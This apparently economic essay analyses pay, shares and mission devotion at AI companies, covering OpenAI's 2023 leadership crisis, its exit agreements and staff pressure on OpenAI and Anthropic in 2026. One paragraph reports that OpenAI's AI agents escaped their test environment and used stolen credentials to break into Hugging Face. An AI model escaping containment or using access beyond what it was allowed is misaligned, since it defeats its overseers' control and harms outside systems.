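OpenAI's first recruits seem to have accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. In 2015 co-founder Greg Brockman took the ten researchers he most wanted to a Napa Valley winery for a day and gave them three weeks to decide whether to join. Nine did. Large technology companies heard about the plan and made last-minute offers big enough to delay the new lab's announcement. Wojciech Zaremba, an early recruit, said he had offers of two or three times his market value, which OpenAI did not match. If OpenAI paid him his market value, he gave up between half and two-thirds of what he could have earned, compared with 20 to 25% for the biologists in Stern's study.

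OpenAI may have paid no less than ordinary industry employers. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, said that OpenAI paid people as if they worked in industry. Brockman said the lab would not match the most extravagant salaries but wanted to pay well, and it offered stock options in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Sam Altman ran. The rival offers were also unusual. Zaremba thought they were partly meant to stop OpenAI from forming, and said they put him off. He drew conclusions about the employers from the size of their offers, as the Ugandan women did when they took high pay as a sign that a health job was really about selling soap.

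Ilya Sutskever turned down a compelling offer to stay at Google and said he chose OpenAI partly for the strength of the group and largely for its mission. OpenAI also planned to publish most of its research, and scientists will accept less pay in order to publish, even if they don't care whether their employer succeeds.

According to OpenAI, its founders realized that the mission would take billions of dollars a year and decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit entity. When Elon Musk withheld funding during the negotiations, Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. OpenAI set up the for-profit company in 2019, and it could pay staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits.

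By 2025 some of OpenAI's top researchers earned more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Besley and Ghatak's model would explain these offers if some researchers had a higher θ at Safe Superintelligence than at OpenAI, so that OpenAI had to make up the difference in money. But a researcher who cared only about money might also have wanted early shares in a new company.

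### Meta's offers and the refusal to match them

In June 2025, reports emerged that Meta was offering researchers at rival companies signing bonuses of $100 million. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that at least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) describes the largest reported offer, $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta disputed the figure. Tulloch refused the offer that summer but moved to Meta in October.

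Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, told his researchers in a memo that missionaries would beat mercenaries. He reportedly also appealed to their financial interest, saying that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's.

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match individual offers. The company assigns each recruit to a level with fixed pay and does not negotiate (Shibu, 2025, *'We Don't Negotiate'*). Amodei said that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg happened to choose that employee for an offer. He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which he believed money could not buy, and he doubted that it was getting the most committed people.

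Unless it expects many employees to leave, a company with a fixed pay scale saves money by refusing to match a rival's offer, whatever it believes about their devotion. Suppose 50 people share a level and a rival offers one of them an extra $20 million. Matching the offer for everyone at that level would cost $1 billion, and matching it for one person would annoy the other 49.

The same pay scale limits how much less the company can pay devoted staff, because the rate for each level must be high enough for the least devoted person it needs at that level. Anyone more devoted is like the nurse on $70,000, and will put up with a good deal of drift from the company's mission before leaving.

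Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, despite trying hard. The independent figures on staff turnover come from two firms. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported how many recruits stayed at each company for two years. The measure covers people hired at least two years earlier, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). The next edition, SignalFire (2026), gives no such figures for individual AI companies. The nearest update comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies using public information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published Zeki's counts of how many people each company hired for every one who left.

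| | Stayed two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Burleigh cited the retention figures alongside Amodei's remarks about Meta, but SignalFire published them on May 20, 2025, before the reports of Meta's offers. The figures cover people who joined by the spring of 2023, when Anthropic was about two years old. DeepMind's retention rate was only two percentage points below Anthropic's, although DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest companies. DeepMind also reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses, which barred them from working for rivals for six to twelve months on full pay.

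A fast-growing company will have many hires per departure even if many people leave. If a company of 100 loses 10 people, its ratio of hires to departures is 2 if it hires 20 and 16 if it hires 160. Zeki puts the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Growth therefore explains only part of the gap between their ratios.

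DeepMind's decline is better evidence that the kind of work matters, because DeepMind changed its work while its ratio of hires to departures was falling. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left. Since then it has concentrated on Google's commercial models and tightened its rules on publication, including a six-month embargo on some papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google. Stern's biologists might have reacted in roughly the same way if their employers had stopped letting them publish. But current and former DeepMind staff also mentioned low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the attraction of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

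### Cash now or shares later

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, talked to researchers who had received large offers. He told MacLellan that many who refused were betting that their shares in a younger company would one day be worth more than the cash. Others said they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilization.

Anthropic's valuation rose about tenfold after Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. When he refused, the company was about to raise money at a valuation of some $170 billion. It listed its shares in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

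The company's value had risen about tenfold, but the value of an existing holder's stake rose by less because Anthropic had issued new shares to investors. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). When it went public, it issued about 1.4 billion new shares through the public offering and a private placement (overfeed.news, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*, 2026). That was about 8% of the roughly 18 billion shares that the first day's closing price implies. These three sales would have reduced an earlier holder's percentage of the company by about a fifth. Other investments and share awards to new staff would have reduced it further, so the example below assumes a total reduction of a third.

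Suppose that in mid-2025 a rival offered an Anthropic researcher $100 million in cash to leave. She would lose her unvested Anthropic shares if she left, and her salary would be the same in either job. The table shows what those shares would later be worth if they started at $20 million or $60 million.

| Anthropic's later value | Shares first worth $20 million | Shares first worth $60 million |
|---|---|---|
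| $170 billion | $13 million | $40 million |
| $500 billion | $39 million | $118 million |
| $1 trillion | $78 million | $235 million |
| $1.76 trillion | $138 million | $414 million |

With $20 million in shares, she would have been $38 million better off by staying, but she could not have known that in 2025. The shares would beat the cash only if Anthropic reached about $1.3 trillion, more than seven times its valuation at the time. If she expected it to reach $500 billion, she expected to lose $61 million by refusing the cash, and something other than money must have made up for it. If she had $60 million in shares and the same expectation, she could have refused without caring about the mission, because the company needed to reach only $425 billion.

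A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of devotion when the person has a small stake, or when she could take the cash and still keep her shares. But someone with $50 million in shares that she can keep may not much want another $100 million, so even then refusing might not be much of a sacrifice.

Besides money and a mission, researchers may want computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some expect AI to take over much of their work soon, which makes them more eager to earn as much as possible now.

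The outcome of the bet still changes from week to week. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in the offering and closed their first day at $97.17. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a close of $119.68 on December 3. In the example, shares that began at $20 million would have been worth about $105 million at the low, barely more than the cash offer, and about $170 million on December 3.

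### What the listing means for staff

At the offer price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees together held shares and options worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Most held much less. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million.

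An employee with $44 million in shares would oppose a decision that raised the share price by 10% only if she valued the damage to the mission at more than $4.4 million. The same applies to an altruist who plans to donate her shares, because a lower price would leave less for the causes she supports. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

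Staff can reduce this conflict by selling shares. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announced its 2026 results. Some had already sold shares privately, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. An employee with $44 million in stock who sold the full 45% at the offer price would have about $20 million in cash before tax and $24 million in shares. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost her $2.4 million instead of $4.4 million, and she could easily afford to resign.

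The listing also gave employees other than the founders special shares that carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff devoted to the founders would help them do so, but staff devoted to the mission could restrain the founders by withholding their votes.

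### Testing recruits for belief

In mid-2026 a source told Axios that Amodei worried about new recruits coming for the money and not the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* recounts that the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company.

The field experiments on recruitment only partly support Amodei's worry. High pay put off committed applicants in Uganda but not in Mexico. The Ugandan women knew little else about the job, whereas most AI researchers already know a good deal about Anthropic. In Zambia, careful selection made up for a less public-spirited applicant pool, so the effect of high pay at Anthropic depends largely on whether its interviewers can recognize commitment.

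Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic asks candidates a blunt question about money. *Anthropic面试流程曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of her report, says that every candidate has a culture interview. One candidate said the interviewer asked how he would feel if the company gave up its AI business for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that he admitted he would be unhappy and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, reported that OpenAI was trying out something similar.

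Candidates can rehearse for such questions. Some applicants to Anthropic pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells mock interviews, said a few thousand dollars is easy to justify if it raises a person's salary by $200,000 a year.

Suppose three in ten able applicants care about the mission. If 90% of those applicants pass the interview and only 30% of the others do, 56% of those who pass care about the mission. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 80%, that share falls to 33%, slightly above the 30% expected without the interview.

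In Cassar's model, workers who care about the mission have an incentive to pretend they care less. Anthropic's fixed pay reverses that incentive. Because candidates cannot negotiate, they gain nothing by hiding their interest in the mission, while those with little interest can get a very well-paid job by exaggerating it.

*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei has also asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He expects a company that hears this five times to get "really sick of it". In Hirschman's terms, this adds voice (stating the objection) to exit (going elsewhere), since a rival that only loses candidates may not know which of its policies put them off. But someone who chose Anthropic for its shares may prefer to give a more principled reason.

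Anthropic's size makes it harder to select staff who care about its mission. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and some former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It is much easier to find nine researchers who would give up a great deal of money for a mission than to find thousands, so any pay discount should shrink as the company grows, even if the early staff care as much as ever. Newcomers may also arrive faster than committed colleagues can mentor them, which is the danger for a fast-growing company in Besley and Ghatak's model of how motivation spreads.

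### Data that would reveal a discount

Economists cannot tell from average salaries whether Anthropic's staff accept less than they could get elsewhere, since the company may hire more capable people. Stern's method would help, but it requires the full terms of each offer, including the number of shares, when the researcher could sell them, and the computing power, publication rights and seniority that came with the job. Anthropic's listing makes the comparison easier, because its shares now have a market price, as those of Meta and Google do. For offers made before November 2026, economists would also need to know what the researcher expected the shares to be worth.

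Because Anthropic doesn't adjust its offers to the candidate, a candidate's devotion to its mission affects which offer she accepts, not how much Anthropic offers her. Economists could therefore look for the pay gap at which candidates split evenly between Anthropic and a rival. If half choose Anthropic when Meta offers $1 million a year more, the typical candidate values the other differences between the two jobs at $1 million a year. To isolate the value of the mission, economists would have to study candidates whose two offers differed little apart from pay and mission.

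Accountants, recruiters and lawyers may offer a cleaner test than researchers of whether people accept lower pay for a mission, as generic occupations did in the Swedish study. They also have no use for large amounts of computing power, which could attract researchers regardless of mission. SignalFire found that recruiting and human resources account for 9.2% of staff at six leading AI companies, finance for 5.1% and legal work for 2.3%, all higher percentages than at the big technology companies. The comparison would have to include shares as well as cash, because an accountant might accept less cash at Anthropic to get the shares.

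Departures would provide further evidence. If people stay mainly for the shares, more of them should leave once they have sold them, or after a lasting fall in the price lowers the value of their remaining awards. People who stay for the mission should respond less to the share price and more to changes in what the company does. The clearest evidence would come from a dispute in which staff had to risk their shares to defend the mission.

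## OpenAI staff and the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to the mission, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to resign in an effort to reverse the decision, which put valuable shares at risk.

The board controlled the for-profit company that Altman ran. David Schizer, a governance expert engaged by Elon Musk's lawyers for his lawsuit against OpenAI, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Helen Toner,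 one of the four, later testified that the reason was a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night.

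The jury in Musk's case decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. But the case produced sworn accounts of why some people signed the letter. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers chose which former insiders to call, so these witnesses are not a fair sample of the staff.

### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, many employees were about to sell some of their shares. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders, according to Best of AI. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in April. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and could close as soon as December. Fortune (2023) called the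 sale "as good as dead" without Altman.

If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Typical equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years. A package of that size granted at the April valuation of $28 billion would have been worth about $6 million at the new price if its value had risen in line with the company's.

Leaving would probably have cost the signers this money, but threatening to leave was a good way to protect it. Suppose an employee had $1.5 million in shares to sell and thought the sale depended on Altman's return. If the letter raised the chance of his return from 20% to 80%, it was worth $900,000 to her. But her own signature was one of hundreds, and if it raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth only $1,500 to her. So the share sale is a better explanation of why staff as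 a group wanted Altman back than of why any one of them signed. Signing risked little, though, since the signers said only that they might leave.

Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion in February.

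### Why staff signed

If money was the main motive, employees with the most shares to sell should have been the most eager to sign the letter. Nobody has published signatures by shareholding, and the comparison would show little because only 23 people didn't sign. Staff motivated mainly by money should also have accepted any chief executive who could save the share sale. They demanded Altman, but investors wanted him back too, so either money or loyalty could explain the demand.

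Employees devoted to Altman himself would have backed him whatever evidence the board had, and would have followed him to Microsoft. Some staff probably would have done so. Several senior researchers resigned on the first day, and on Saturday night, before Microsoft had offered them jobs, most employees publicly declared their support for him and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis. But current and former staff later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was largely a bluff. They considered Microsoft bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving, as DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) recounts. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay.

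Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of Altman's best-informed critics, also signed the letter, according to Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. Sutskever, a co-founder, had written the board a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and had voted to dismiss him. Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

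Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, gave a similar reason, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article from May 2026. She feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If people signed the staff letter to save the mission, some who distrusted Altman should have signed once collapse looked likely and objected again after the danger had passed. Campbell roughly fits this pattern, since she left about a year later when OpenAI dissolved her team.

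The danger that staff feared came largely from their colleagues' threats to leave. Suppose an employee rates OpenAI's value to the mission at 80 under a new chief executive, 60 under Altman and 20 if the company collapses and its staff scatter. She should support the board as long as she thinks the chance of collapse is below one in three. On Friday she might have put it at one in ten. By Monday afternoon, with hundreds of colleagues threatening to leave, she could reasonably have put it at one in two and signed the letter herself. Her signature would then have made collapse look more likely to the next person.

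These explanations came two or more years later, when a principled reason would have sounded better than a financial one. In his October 2025 deposition, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had not worried about losing his equity. His lawyer told him not to state its value. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

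Pressure from colleagues could have added signatures from people who privately doubted Altman or didn't care who ran the company. Zahn reported nearly 600 signatures early on, and The Decoder (2023) reported 650 and then 730. Someone who hadn't signed was one of 170 holdouts when the count was 600, and one of 23 by the end of the day. According to Best of AI, many employees told Business Insider they had felt pressured to sign. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". There was no secret ballot to show how much this pressure mattered. It is more likely to explain the last hundred or so signatures than the first few hundred, because it depends on many people having already signed.

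The board also gave staff little reason to take its side. Like the implementer in Landier and colleagues' model of dissent, OpenAI's staff saw only the decision and could not tell whether the directors had strong evidence against Altman or simply disliked him. Sutskever had sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but he testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

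If silence was the board's main mistake, showing staff the evidence should have reduced the number of signatures. But the evidence might not have persuaded them. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on what Murati told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved. He and Murati also signed despite knowing what was in the memo, although by Monday they were choosing between Altman and a possible collapse. An explanation on Friday might have kept enough staff undecided to prevent that choice.

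By Monday all these motives favored signing, so the number of signatures cannot show which mattered most. Based on the sworn accounts, fear of collapse best explains why the safety-minded staff signed. For the rest of the staff, the share sale is at least as plausible an explanation. A large financial stake may also have made it easier for them to believe that Altman was good for the mission, as Bénabou's model of groupthink would predict.

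### Leverage over the board

OpenAI's staff had unusual power over their leaders because they were hard to replace, almost unanimous, and wanted by other employers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Microsoft and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, were both courting them.

In most of the models, staff discipline a leader by threatening something the leader personally wants, such as profit. OpenAI's directors were supposed to care only about the mission, so the threat could move them only if they thought the mission depended on OpenAI's survival. Executives told them it did. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought this was definitely false at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true. He also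 testified that the board had briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, which might have let other people carry on the mission. The talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

The staff therefore disciplined the board that oversaw Altman and made him harder to remove. Fortune (2024) reported that people with technology and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had ousted him. Campbell testified that she worried the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The jury also saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*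 (April 2026), Olson saw little chance of another such dismissal, although a nonprofit board still controlled the company.

Staff could in principle have used the same leverage to protect the mission from Altman. But they would have had to agree that he was the one endangering it, and the board had not shown them its evidence.

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people and keep it safe. It had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share. That month the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which disbanded the team soon afterwards. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Sutskever gave a different reason, testifying that he had a big new vision that suited a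 new company better.

Late in 2024, OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team, which was preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell found none that let her do the work she wanted, and about half the team left.

Counting departures understates how much this changed the mix of staff. If an employer dissolves a 20-person safety team and ten members leave, it loses ten people, but the number whose job is to study long-term dangers falls from 20 to zero. The ten who stay may be as worried as before, but raising those worries is no longer part of their job, and they have fewer colleagues to back them up. Those who valued the safety research itself are the most likely to leave, because a transfer to a product team preserves their pay but takes away their reason for being there.

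Anthropic's existence made leaving OpenAI easier because Leike could do similar work at a company with a similar stated mission, as Besley and Ghatak's matching model would predict. His departure left OpenAI's leaders with one fewer critic inside the company, although he could still criticize it from outside.

### The exit agreements

People who leave a company can usually criticize it at less risk than those who stay, but OpenAI's exit agreements made criticism very expensive for former employees. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed in Vox on May 17, 2024 that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's explanation that they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which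 they had already earned and was probably worth millions of dollars. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign, according to Vox's follow-up story, which Hasnain quotes.

The penalty was largest for people with the most equity, who had often been there longest and knew the most. Suppose two departing employees are equally worried about OpenAI, and each would give up at most $300,000 to warn the public. The one with $100,000 in vested equity speaks, while the one with $3 million keeps quiet, even though she may know more.

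Departing employees could keep their equity if they stayed silent, so the agreements encouraged critics to leave without saying why. The agreements also kept information from the people who stayed. If ten colleagues leave and none of them complains, the others may conclude that nothing serious is wrong. They would know not to conclude this if they knew about the equity condition, but the agreements kept that secret too.

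Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who said he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle such powerful AI responsibly, refused to sign. His refusal is much stronger evidence of devotion to the mission than a signature on the November letter, because he had nothing to gain financially. Signing the letter put the signers' shares at risk, but it was also likely to save those shares.

Altman apologized the day after Piper's story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman or Kwon, that complicated these accounts. The threat could have done harm even though OpenAI never carried it out, because it could still have kept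 people quiet.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

More former employees spoke out after that. In June 2024 a group that included Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first and of using aggressive tactics to silence people (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The timing suggests that the agreements had kept some people from speaking out, although by then there were also more former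 employees with complaints. They could now criticize OpenAI at much less financial risk, but because they had already left, they couldn't pressure the company by threatening to resign.

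## Staff pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Most of OpenAI's critics in 2024 and 2025 had already left the company. In 2026 serving employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google objected in public, and several times leaders then moved toward their employees' position.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the year's first dispute, staff and leaders were largely on the same side. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, although it was a competitor. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in (quoted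 in Reece, 2026). They thought this could work only if staff didn't know where the others stood.

Suppose Google and OpenAI would each turn down a military contract if the other did too, but not otherwise, because refusing alone would only hand the work to a competitor. If each expects the other to accept, both will accept, although both would rather have refused. A public letter can prevent this, even if nobody threatens to resign, by showing each company's leaders that the other's staff are likely to resist.

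Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers later complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. In October the company was still in court over the Pentagon designating it a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic's leaders had themselves asked for the restrictions, so staff may only have reinforced a position that leaders already held.

### The July statement on pacing

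In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI systems might soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

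The staff who signed did not ask their own employers to slow down, and they risked little by signing because their bosses signed too. Those bosses included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive and chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

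A leader can sincerely support a common slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $20 billion if its competitors kept building, but only $3 billion if they all paused too. A chief executive who valued the added safety at $5 billion would sign the statement and continue development. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point in his comment on the statement, writing that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

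The same month, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of the environment where it was testing them. With the help of stolen credentials, they had then broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated this and other incidents. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) describes the pauses as partly a response to rising concern among staff. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

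### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. He suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

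Coxon told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. Someone who leaves because of what he expects leaders to do is harder to satisfy than someone who objects to a decision they can reverse.

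A single resignation by a recent recruit would have done Anthropic little harm. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, had resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, complained that the letter contained almost no specifics. Sharma's post drew about a million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Coxon's had drawn 169 million by September 13 and attributes the difference to the people inside the companies who publicly agreed with Coxon.

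Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both endorsed Coxon's description of the risk but, unlike him, stayed at the company.

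Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he did not adopt Coxon's remedy, writing that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

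Coxon may have affected the timing and readership of Amodei's essay more than its content. Four days is a short time to change a company's strategy, and Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months, citing the speed of progress since the summer. He had also signed the July statement.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone.

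### OpenAI's politics

OpenAI's staff also spent their own money against their leaders' politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, opposed Alex Bores, a candidate in a New York congressional primary in June who supported states' right to regulate AI safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, staff and leaders gave to the same side.

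Some researchers had also openly criticized a pro-AI political group that Brockman funded, and by the end of September he had dropped his plan to give it a further $25 million. OpenAI, which had resisted state regulation, backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about the change.

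An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Suppose a political donation would bring a company a net benefit of $5 million, and losing a leading researcher would cost it $100 million. The company should cancel the donation if it raises the chance of her leaving by more than five percentage points. She doesn't have to threaten to leave, as long as leaders can guess how she feels.

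OpenAI disputed this explanation. A spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate, but that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drove its policies. The two accounts can both be true, because researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do. If researchers changed executives' minds by describing what they saw, they had influence, but they did not discipline executives in the economists' sense, which requires leaders to fear some loss.

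A person close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had just signed with the president.

### The firing of three safety researchers

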